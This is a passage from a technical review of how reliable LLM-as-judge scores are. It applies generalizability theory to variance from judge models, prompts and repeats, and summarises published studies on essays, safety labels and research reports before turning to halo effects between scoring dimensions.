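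The minimum detectable difference can also be estimated more precisely, because its formula doesn't include the variance of the objects being compared. In Anand's data on 42 systems, that variance had an uncertainty of more than 100%, while the minimum detectable difference was accurate to about 7%.

### Adding prompts, models and repeats

Most teams want to vary more than the judge model. If every report gets a score from every model under every prompt, with several repeats in each cell, each score is a sum of nine parts:

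score = μ + p + q + m + pq + pm + qm + pqm + e

Here μ is the overall mean, and p, q and m are the effects of the report, the prompt wording and the judge model. The letter p stands for "person", the usual object of measurement in educational testing. A pair of letters stands for an interaction. For example, pm is the amount by which one model favors a particular report more than the model's general severity would predict. The last term, e, covers variation between repeats and anything else left unexplained.

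With Q prompts, M models and R repeats, the error variance for rankings is

σ²(δ) = σ²(pq)/Q + σ²(pm)/M + σ²(pqm)/(QM) + σ²(e)/(QMR)

and the error variance for scores used at face value is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/Q + σ²(m)/M + σ²(qm)/(QM)

The coefficients have the same form as before:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

Only components that involve p appear in σ²(δ), because only they can change the order of the reports. The number of repeats divides only σ²(e), so adding repeats cannot reduce error from the prompt or the model.

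### Kishore's simulated study

Kishore's tutorial applies these formulas to the 7,200 simulated scores described earlier, which come from three models and four prompts. Kishore generated the scores from the same decomposition, using variances chosen in advance, and rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 5. The tutorial therefore shows how the method works but provides no evidence about how real models behave.

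| Source | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, σ²(p) | 1.089 | 0.845 to 1.456 |
| Prompts, σ²(q) | 0.053 | 0.016 to 0.996 |
| Models, σ²(m) | 0.077 | 0.020 to 4.136 |
| Response × prompt, σ²(pq) | 0.052 | 0.041 to 0.068 |
| Response × model, σ²(pm) | 0.154 | 0.126 to 0.191 |
| Prompt × model, σ²(qm) | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.052 |
| Response × prompt × model, σ²(pqm) | 0.072 | 0.064 to 0.083 |
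| Repeats and residual, σ²(e) | 0.108 | 0.104 to 0.112 |

Repeated scores from the same prompt and model agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94 across the 12 combinations of prompt and model, but Eρ² for a single score is only 0.74. The variance components explain this gap. If a combination scores certain responses too high or too low, it tends to do so in every repeat, so the error looks like a real difference between responses. The coefficient is 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93 if σ²(pq), σ²(pm) and σ²(pqm) count as signal, and 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74 if they count as error.

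| Prompts | Models | Repeats | Calls per response | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five repeats of one configuration raise Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.78, and unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.80. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models give 0.88. One model could not quite reach that with any number of prompts, because σ²(pm) alone would keep Eρ² below 0.88. Adding repeats to go from 12 calls to 60 raises Eρ² by 0.01.

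Based on the same components, the 12-call design would narrow the 95% interval for one response's face-value score from about ±1.4 points with a single call to about ±0.7, which is still wide on a five-point scale. These figures also don't show the bias toward longer responses that Kishore built into the simulated models.

### Fitting the model to an incomplete table

The hand calculation needs a score in every cell, but real studies usually have missing scores. Kishore and Messing both use a linear mixed model, fitted by restricted maximum likelihood (REML) with the R package lme4. Kishore's model treats each response, prompt, model and combination of them as a random draw from a distribution centered on zero. The software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, adjusting for having estimated the mean from the same data. On Kishore's complete table, it gave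 the same variance components as the hand method to three decimals. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

In practice, scores are often not missing at random. When Anand switched to a protocol with longer prompts, he had to drop one judge because it returned so many empty answers, and he also lost 12 of the 50 questions. If a judge fails mostly on the longest reports, the remaining scores cover an easier set of reports, and REML doesn't correct for that unless the statistical model accounts for why the scores are missing.

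Repeat ratings can also be invalid even when none are missing. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored earlier answers and returned them for 99.8% of the repeat calls. The measured variation between repeats was zero, as if every judge were perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem only because the logs included an identifier for each response. A team should check these identifiers before concluding that a judge doesn't vary.

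### Negative estimates and wide intervals

A variance cannot be negative, but the hand method can produce a negative estimate. If Judge 1 had scored each report one point lower and Judge 2 one point higher, all three judges would average 6, the judge mean square would be 0, and the estimated component would be (0 − 0.667) / 4 = −0.167. Negative estimates occur by chance when the true component is small compared with the residual error. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, recommends a larger sample as a possible remedy and notes that analysts often set such estimates to zero in the D-study. Such a zero means that the component was too small to detect, so reporting that the source has no effect is misleading. A large negative estimate is a reason to check whether the model fits the design.

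Imprecise estimates are a bigger problem for most studies of judges. Kishore's interval for the variance in model severity is wide, from 0.020 to 4.136, because it is based on only three models. Across that interval, Φ for a single call ranges from 0.19 to 0.70. The upper end is hardly believable, since a variance of 4.136 would mean that models typically differ from the average by two points on a five-point scale. When few models are available, Kishore suggests a Bayesian analysis, which can rule out such values by starting from a plausible range.

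Prompts are easier to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. When a variance is estimated directly from normally distributed values, the upper limit of its 95% interval is about 14 times the estimate with four values and about 3.3 times with ten.

The intervals for σ²(pq) and σ²(pm) are much narrower because 120 responses contribute to them. Eρ² is therefore easier to estimate than Φ, which also depends on the severity components. But the narrow interval for σ²(pm) assumes that the tendency to score particular responses unusually high or low is equally strong in all models. Three models are too few to test this assumption, and a fourth could show a much stronger tendency.

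### Scores near the top of the scale

The formulas assume that the step from 9 to 10 equals the step from 5 to 6, and that a lenient judge can always add another point. But model judges often score so close to the maximum that they have little room to go higher. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and then judged one another's answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave the three strongest models average scores between 9.62 and 9.88.

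A scale's upper limit can make a difference in severity look like a disagreement about quality. If Judge 1 in the hand-worked table became two points more generous, its scores would be 11, 9, 8 and 8, and Eρ² would stay at 0.73. But the scale ends at 10, so report A gets 10 and loses part of its lead. The report component falls from 1.778 to 1.333, the residual rises from 0.667 to 0.75, and Eρ² drops to 0.64.

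Stanford AIMS Lab considers the equal-step assumption usually acceptable for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. An ordinal model instead assumes a continuous quality underneath the scores and estimates the thresholds at which a judge moves from one score to the next. If a judge rarely gives a 10, the model can attribute this to a high top threshold rather than to low quality in the reports. Zhu and colleagues kept the linear model because ordinal models don't provide the simple variance formulas that their allocation method needs. A reasonable compromise is to plan with the linear model and, if many scores are at either end of the scale, check the conclusions with an ordinal one.

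### Why fixing the models raises the coefficient

Treating the M judge models as fixed, as described earlier, moves σ²(pm)/M from the error variance to the universe-score variance, which becomes σ²(p) + σ²(pm)/M. The severity term σ²(m)/M also drops out of the error, so Φ for the 12-call design in Kishore's study rises from 0.90 to 0.96.

The change is larger for a single judge. By the same formula, Eρ² for one prompt, one model and one repeat rises from 0.74 to 0.84, although the scores are identical. The 0.74 measures how well the scores predict the verdict of any comparable model under any accepted prompt, while the 0.84 measures how well they predict the verdict of this one model.

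Developers often need the narrower claim, for example to compare two drafts with the judge they will continue to use. That claim stops applying when the provider replaces the judge model. The lower figure is the appropriate one for a claim that a report is insightful when no judge is named.

### Budgeting for the average of a system

For a benchmark that compares systems (s) across tasks (t) and judges (j), Anand gives the error variance for rankings as

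σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/T + σ²(sj)/J + σ²(stj)/(TJ) + σ²(e)/(TJR)

where T is the number of tasks, J the number of judges and R the number of repeats. More tasks shrink every term except σ²(sj)/J, the error from judges that favor particular systems. With one judge, Eρ² can therefore never exceed σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)), however many tasks the benchmark has.

On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, this ceiling was 0.798, so no number of questions would get a single judge to 0.80. Reaching 0.75 would take either two judges on 30 questions or one judge on 77. Anand concludes that a benchmark with a moderate number of questions should add judges before adding more questions. The argument is even stronger for research reports, because each new task also requires a new report from every system.

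Some projects need the average score itself, such as the share of responses that are safe. Messing projected the standard error of that average for 360 possible designs on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. With 141 responses, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many ratings as the original design. Using fewer responses and more judges would cut the original standard error by 9% without increasing the number of ratings.

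In Messing's simulations under the standard assumptions, a D-study always identified the most useful design change. But a D-study can only compare sources of error that the pilot study varied.

### Rotating judges instead of using them all

CyclicJudge is a way to spread a fixed number of judge calls over a panel. Zhu and colleagues wanted to estimate the average score that a panel of K judges would give a system. They compared three ways to spend B calls on each task:

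- The system writes B/K answers, and all K judges score each one.
- The system writes B answers, and a randomly chosen judge scores each one.
- The system writes B answers, and the judges take turns.

Let σ²(g) be the variance between a system's answers to the same task, σ²(j) the variance in severity between judges, and σ²(e) the remaining error. Leaving out the differences between tasks, which are the same for all three methods, the variance of a system's average over n tasks is:

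| Method | Variance × nB | Value for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | Kσ²(g) + σ²(e) | 2.82 |
| Random judge | σ²(g) + σ²(j) + σ²(e) | 2.70 |
| Rotation | σ²(g) + σ²(e) | 1.75 |

Rotation removes σ²(j) because each judge scores the same number of answers, so the effects of lenient and severe judges cancel out. Using all judges on each answer also removes σ²(j), but it leaves fewer answers per system, so an unusually good or bad answer has more influence on the average. Rotation's advantage over using all judges is therefore (K − 1)σ²(g)/(nB). This advantage disappears when a system's answers hardly vary, as with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the estimate of σ²(g) on MT-Bench was zero. Using all judges beats random assignment when σ²(j) is more than K − 1 times σ²(g).

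Zhu and colleagues also tested how often each method changed the top-ranked model, compared with a reference ranking from all five judges and all ten answers per question. With five calls per question, a single judge put a different model first in 51% of 5,000 resamples, compared with 33% for random judges, 27% for all judges and 20% for rotation. With 50 calls per question, rotation changed the winner only 0.2% of the time, but a single judge still did so about half the time. On MindEval, a mental-health benchmark, all three panel methods always produced the same winner as the reference.

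With only one call per task, the judges rotate across tasks. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, for example, each of five judges would score 20. The order of the tasks must be random, or one judge might get all the economics questions. If the same judge scores every system's report on a given task, the systems are also graded equally severely on that task.

The comparison assumes that only judge calls cost money. This matters for research reports because rotation needs B reports per task, while using all K judges needs only B/K. If writing another report costs w times as much as a judge call, then by the same variance formulas, using all the judges is better whenever w is greater than Kσ²(g)/σ²(e). For Qwen on MT-Bench this threshold is 0.9, so using all the judges would be better even if writing an answer cost about as much as judging it. A report that takes an agent many searches and model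 calls may cost much more to write than to grade once.

Rotation is also the wrong method for comparing individual reports, because it cancels severity only in averages over many reports.

### Judges with different prices and noise

Using the same number of calls for every report can be wasteful when some reports are harder to score consistently. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats each answer as having its own unknown variance and allocates calls to keep the largest error as small as possible. Suppose repeated scores have a variance of 0.9 for one report and 0.1 for another, and 20 calls are available. Ten calls per report give standard errors of 0.30 and 0.10, while 18 calls for the first and two for the second give 0.22 for both. However, if all the calls use the same configuration, allocating them this way reduces only the error from variation between repeats, which was a minor source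 of error in Kishore's simulation.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, 2026) extends the problem to judges with different prices. Its method weights each score by the inverse of its variance, so consistent judges count for more, and estimates the unknown variances as scoring proceeds. It assumes that scores are independent and judges are unbiased. If a judge is biased, the method could still give it a large weight, because a model that scores every long report too high by the same amount has a low variance.

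### What the projections assume about errors

A D-study assumes that judges' errors are independent, so it divides judge error by the number of judges. It also assumes that future judges, prompts and reports will resemble those in the pilot. Independence is harder to defend because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a labeling task with known answers. If errors were independent, fewer than one item should have fooled all nine judges. In fact, 51 items did, or 5.1% of the total. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

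k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges choosing between pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On two other datasets the figures were 3.36 and 2.89. All these results concern short verdicts that are right or wrong, so the numbers may differ for scores on long reports.

A G-study based only on judges' scores counts errors that all the judges share, such as the length bonus described earlier, as real differences between reports. Suppose shared errors unrelated to quality account for 0.5 of the between-report variance of 1.778 in the hand-worked example. Eρ² with three judges is still 0.89, but real quality accounts for only 1.278 / 2.0, or 64%, of the variance in the average scores. With unlimited judges, Eρ² would approach 1.00, but the share due to real quality would rise only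 to 72%.

Errors that only some judges share are also a problem. In a panel of five open-weight models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. If all the models in a pilot come from one provider, the analysis counts their shared preferences as differences between reports, and the D-study overestimates how well the scores would hold up with another provider's judges. Including several providers in the pilot lets the analysis count those preferences as error. Detecting errors that all the judges share requires scores from outside the panel, such as those of human experts.

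## What variance studies of model graders have found

Most studies that separate the sources of error find that scores vary more between judge models than between reruns of the same model. There are exceptions, and the share of error from each source varies widely with the texts, the judges and the rubric. Nearly all the evidence comes from essays, short answers and safety labels. Studies of research reports have mostly measured how consistent one judge's scores are across reruns.

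### Twelve judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models from four providers score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each. The essays covered eight topics from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge gave every essay five competency scores, which add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. All the judges received the same rubric prompt and ran at a temperature of 0.7.

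| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essay, within a topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% | 16 |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeats | 7.8% | 43 |

A typical judge was 64 points more severe or more lenient than the average judge. After correcting for that, it was still off by about 59 points on any particular essay, and it repeated this error from run to run. For comparing essays on the same topic, the components imply these coefficients:

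| Design | Eρ² (ranking) | Φ (face value) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Unlimited calls to a single judge would raise Eρ² only to 0.80. But when each judge was compared only with its own reruns, nine of the 12 reached a dependability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three reached it with two.

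Much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting. When Sunkavalli reran a sample of 125 essays at temperature zero, between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats disappeared, depending on the judge, while average severity moved by no more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature would therefore make each judge more consistent without bringing the judges closer together in severity.

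The decomposition has no component for prompt wording because it used only one rubric prompt. A separate check suggests that wording can matter. Paraphrasing the rubric left the judges' order of severity almost unchanged in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it considerably on a set of English essays (0.56). Sunkavalli also capped the output at 100 tokens, which left no room for the written analysis that judges of research reports usually produce before scoring. The sampling was stratified by human score, so the essays' share of the variance would differ in an ordinary sample.

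### Coefficients by dimension

Sunkavalli's variance components describe the total score. Song, Lee and Jiao estimated them separately for task completion, delivery and language use in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). Thirty students of Mandarin at US colleges each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies for an experimental version of the AP Chinese exam. Two trained raters and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each of the 120 texts a holistic score from 0 to 6 and a score on each of the three dimensions. The models received the rubric and sample answers at several score levels.

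The table gives the variance components for the models. The last two columns show how reliably one rater's score of one text ranks the students.

| Task and dimension | Student | Student × task | Student × judge | Residual | Eρ², model | Eρ², human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, task completion | 0.363 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Story, delivery | 0.338 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.315 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
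| Story, language use | 0.289 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.376 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Email, task completion | 0.426 | 0.462 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Email, delivery | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.030 | 0.388 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Email, language use | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.398 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

On the holistic score, the models' coefficients were 0.39 for stories and 0.29 for emails, against 0.57 and 0.54 for the human raters.

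These figures are low partly because students performed unevenly across tasks, which is a problem for measuring students but not for grading a text. Someone comparing texts written for the same task can count this student-by-task variance as signal. Doing so raises one model's coefficients to 0.46–0.53 for stories and 0.60–0.69 for emails, and the human raters' coefficients to 0.71–0.77 for stories and 0.87–0.90 for emails. The same distinction applies between measuring research agents and comparing individual reports.

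The dimensions differed little, and 30 students are too few to conclude that language use is inherently harder to score than task completion. Each model also scored each text only once, so the large residual could come from stable disagreements about particular texts or from run-to-run noise. Several of the models are now old, and newer ones might agree more closely.

A panel of one human and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. Adding a rater did not always help, though. For emails, a panel of one human and one model was more reliable than one human and two models, because a simple average of three scores gives the models two-thirds of the weight. The usual D-study formula does not predict this, since it assumes that every added rater is as good as those already on the panel.

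### Disagreement over borderline cases

In safety classification, a few borderline items can produce most of the disagreement. Messing took 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, collected responses from four systems and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items. Three judges labeled each item safe or unsafe under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times per combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

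The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, compared with about 4% for prompt wording. The judges agreed on most items, and 94% of all labels were "safe". They disagreed mainly on questions such as whether a partial refusal was adequate. No single judge was responsible for the interaction, which still accounted for between 33% and 45% of the variance when any one judge was left out.

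The 43.9% figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because it depends on the statistical model and the panel of judges. It comes from treating a safe-or-unsafe label as a number, while a logistic model of the same data gives an interaction share of 87%. In a further analysis with different sets of judges, the share was 60.6% for three closed frontier models, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 23.8% for the original mix. Choosing only the strongest models therefore doesn't guarantee agreement.

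Based on the main components, using one judge instead of three would increase the variance of the estimated safety rate by 106%, while doubling the number of items would reduce it by 38.7%. The lowest standard error available at each price falls little after about 1,000 calls, which is why the design with three judges and three wordings, described earlier, captured most of the possible improvement.

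Disagreement can also help locate errors. In another of Messing's tests, nine people labeled each of 50 texts by the country it favored. The more a text's label varied across 45 combinations of prompt, model judge and temperature, the less often those labels matched the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). A team could send the research reports whose grades vary most to expert review, but this would miss any report that all the judges misread in the same way.

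### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

A typical benchmark calculates its confidence interval from the spread of scores across items under one judge and one prompt. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of judge and prompt.

Suppose sampling the items gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the choice of judge and prompt typically shifts the result by another 2. The usual 95% interval of ±3.9 points accounts only for the sampling error, so it would contain the right value about 83% of the time. Using four times as many items would narrow the interval to ±2 points but would not reduce the shift from the judge and prompt, so the interval would contain the right value only 62% of the time.

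Messing found this in real scores. On the safety items, the ordinary 95% interval had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for an interval that included the other sources of error. For 1-to-5 ratings of political ideology, coverage was 49% for the ordinary interval and 93% for the one that included the other sources.

In Messing's simulations, a pilot of 180 calls (30 items, two wordings and three repeats) was enough to find the largest component of variance. Estimating disagreement between judges also requires a second judge on at least some of the items. At the 13 cents per grading that Du and colleagues reported, 180 gradings of research reports would cost about $23.

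### Prompt wording and scoring protocol

Messing's 4% for prompt wording is probably too low for prompts in general. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants as paraphrases of one instruction, so they are more alike than prompts by five different researchers would be. Judges still mattered more than wording in a simulation, based on the ideology ratings, of how far a developer could inflate a score by choosing among configurations. Reporting the best of ten configurations added 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings reduced that gain by 12%, while averaging over three judges reduced it by 30%.

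Changing the rubric or the scale can have a much larger effect than paraphrasing. Anand compared a generic 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and provide reference answers for math, reasoning and coding questions. With the same systems, questions and judges, MT-Bench's instructions raised the share of variance due to real differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3.

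Anand also asked four judges to choose between each system's answer and a baseline answer, in both orders. The judges' disagreement about particular systems nearly vanished, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986. That estimate comes from 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, was above every ceiling Anand measured for pointwise scoring with the generic rubric. However, pairwise comparison introduces position bias.

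These results suggest improving the rubric before paying for a large panel. It is not yet known whether the task-specific criteria of DeepResearch Bench have a similar effect on long reports.

### Errors that judges share

The studies so far measure agreement among judges, which can be high even when the judges are wrong. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared model ratings with an outside measure. Sixteen models rated transcripts of elementary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several families of prompts. The outside measure was how much each teacher's students had learned over the year, adjusted for prior achievement and other factors. Hardy and Kim then split the variance of the squared difference between the ratings and this measure.

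| Source of variation in squared error | Median share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Prompt family | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.58 |
| Model × prompt family | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Model × aspect × transcript | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Model × prompt family × transcript | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Remainder | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.29 |

These are shares of the variation in error, so they can't be compared directly with Sunkavalli's or Messing's components. Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the model or prompt does little to improve grading. That holds if the goal is to find a model or prompt that is better across the board. But the terms that involve the model add up to nearly half of the variation, so the choice of model greatly affects the error on individual transcripts, though not in a consistent direction. The interval for prompt families is also too wide to show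 that their effect is small.

An error of the same size in every case would not appear in any of these shares, because it becomes part of the overall mean. Other results in the paper provide evidence of shared errors. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to expert ratings, and combining models often made the match with student learning worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts. Even an excellent rater would show large errors when compared with student learning, because a transcript covers part of one lesson and the outcome reflects a whole year. That noise does not explain why the models' ratings were so similar to one another.

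*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether majority voting removes errors. One judge chose the better of two answers several times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority choice was used. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

That example is limited evidence, because a judge that is right less than half the time would get worse even with independent votes. The correlations between errors, which are more informative, ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by the Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. In Yang and colleagues' model of correlated votes, a judge that is right 67.8% of the time, as Qwen3-32B was, would stay at 68% with five votes if the correlation were 0.95, but would reach 81% if the votes were independent.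 Their model predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave an error of 8 or 9 points.

If a judge's errors are highly correlated across repeated votes, the judge is consistent, so the most repeatable judges gain the least from voting. Mixing models should help more, but Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also performed worse than they would have with independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* similarly found an average correlation of 0.39 between different models.

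### Repeated scoring of research reports

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reports with text and images, found that scores were far more repeatable on some dimensions than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each of 105 fixed reports five times, mostly at a temperature of 0.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written 54 of the reports and GPT-5.4 the other 51. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of variance in single scores that comes from differences between reports rather than from reruns. It also shows the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of scores as a percentage of their mean.

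| Module | ICC, Gemini reports | ICC, GPT reports | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality (FLAE) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 16% and 18% |
| Citation support (TRACE, without its visual check) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 21% and 21% |
| Visual evidence check (VEF) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 56% and 46% |
| Match between text and images (MOSAIC) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 8% and 10% |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.61 | 16% and 16% |

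Report quality had a lower coefficient of variation than citation support but a much lower ICC. This is probably because one strong model's reports are similar in quality but vary more in their citations, so even moderate noise hides the differences in quality. To reach a repeat reliability of 0.80 for report quality, a team would need to average about 10 runs for the Gemini reports and 23 for the GPT reports. The overall ICC of 0.71 or 0.61 does not show this low reliability for report quality.

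Repeatability looks much better in *ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 scored a sample of reports from several systems three times, rating each on five dimensions from 1 to 5. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.07 to 0.15 points, and on every dimension at least 95.8% of reports stayed within half a point.

| Dimension | Average standard deviation between runs | Reports within 0.5 points |
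|---|---|---|
| Informativeness and depth | 0.07 | 100% |
| Coherence and organization | 0.09 | 99.2% |
| Verifiability | 0.15 | 96.7% |
| Visualization quality | 0.13 | 95.8% |
| Source-figure integration | 0.07 | 95.8% |

These numbers can't show whether the judge separates the reports reliably, because Shi and colleagues don't say how much scores vary between reports. A run-to-run standard deviation of 0.15 would mean a reliability of 0.92 if the reports' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.50 if the true scores' standard deviation were also 0.15. Scores for source-figure integration are stable partly because most of the baseline systems include no figures from their sources, and the rubric gives such reports the minimum score of 1.

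Both studies used a single judge. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two judges use checklists to grade the same 989 reports from ten agents. The judges agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 verdicts, but the second scored reports 8.0 points lower on average. One judge's repeat scores for a single report had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which includes the effect of a small change in the prompt. Averaging over 98 tasks reduces this to 0.42 points but does not reduce the 8-point difference between the judges.

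The two judges were almost interchangeable for ranking the agents. Of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge separated by more than one point, the second reversed the order of only one. A team that compares agents could use either judge, but a team with a fixed pass mark would need to recalibrate before switching judges.

### When judges, prompts or repeats dominate

Repeated grading matters most when the texts are close in quality and the judge's scores are unstable, as with the report-quality scores above. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of score variance to differences between repeated runs, based on 50 runs for each of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The true figure is probably lower, since the two judges' separate ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 imply about 42% and 23%. The 44.7% figure, which pools both judges, may include differences between the judges or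 between the answers they scored.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 short answers three times each and found high reliability, with single-run ICCs from 0.935 to 0.977. One model gave exactly the same score in only 36% of comparisons, but the average difference was just 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Differences this small hardly affect the ranking when the answers differ a lot.

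Differences between judges matter most when the rubric leaves room for interpretation, and they are a larger problem when scores are used at face value. In Messing's data on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording for 0.5%. For the safety labels, which required more judgment, the largest component of the variance was disagreement between judges over particular items.

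The choice of panel also affects these results. With nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an older model, Anand's ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench was 0.600 under the generic rubric. With only the six current models, it was 0.798. Both figures are equally correct, but only the second panel is one a team would be likely to use.

None of these studies found ordinary paraphrasing of the prompt to be the largest source of error. That finding applies only to the paraphrases tested, and the main decomposition in Sunkavalli's essay study didn't vary the prompt. Wording is more likely to be the largest source when it changes how the judge interprets a criterion, but prompts that differ in this way aren't the equivalent versions that Kishore recommends testing.

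### What probably carries over to long reports

No published G-study appears to cross long reports with several judge models, prompt wordings and repeats, and estimate the variance components separately for each dimension. *CompareDR* (2026) comes close in one respect, because several judges scored the same 80 reports from four research systems on 20 questions. It reports how far each alternative judge's average score differs from GPT-5.5's, along with an ICC and rank correlations. But these are not a full set of variance components, and it tests repeats in a separate experiment. Two repeats of the 864-grading design described earlier would cost about $225, so cost is not the main obstacle.

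The limit on what repeats can achieve carries over from essays to long reports because it follows from the formulas. Differences in severity also carry over, as the 8-point gap in *RubricAtlas* shows. Judges are also likely to disagree substantially about particular reports, because a long report gives them more to weigh differently, such as strong analysis in one section against missing evidence in another. But averaging many criterion scores could cancel some of that disagreement, so its size is hard to predict from essays.

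A team should not use these percentages to plan a study of research reports. Going by Sunkavalli's 7.8% for repeats, one run would be enough, but the report-quality scores in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* would need ten or more. Until someone publishes variance components for research reports, a team should estimate them from its own pilot.

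## Testing whether dimensions are scored separately

Estimating each dimension's reliability is useful only if the dimension scores measure different qualities. If one overall judgment of a report determines its scores for comprehensiveness, insight and readability, the three scores provide little more information than a single grade. This error is called halo, a term from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who reported in 1920 that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated too highly and too evenly to be credible.

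Later researchers, notably Cooper in 1981, distinguished illusory halo, which is an error introduced by the rater, from true halo, which comes from the people or texts being rated. For example, an agent that finds better sources will often write reports that are both more comprehensive and more insightful, and a good judge should score them high on both.

### Why a high raw correlation proves neither

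Suppose insight and readability scores each have a universe-score variance of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.5. If the real qualities correlate at 0.8 and the judge's errors are independent, the scores will correlate at 0.8/1.5 = 0.53. If the real qualities correlate at only 0.5 but the errors have a covariance of 0.3, the correlation is again (0.5 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.53. The raw correlation is the same in both cases, even though the judge scores the dimensions separately only in the first.

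A low correlation doesn't show that a judge scores the dimensions separately either, because random error lowers it. If the second judge's error variance rose to 1.5 and the shared part stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.32.

In Sunkavalli's essay study, the raw correlations between dimension scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the model judges and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters of English essays. Sunkavalli does not count these correlations as evidence of halo, because they mostly reflect the fact that students who write well in one respect tend to write well in others.

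### Correcting correlations for unreliability

Spearman's correction estimates what a correlation would be without random error. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

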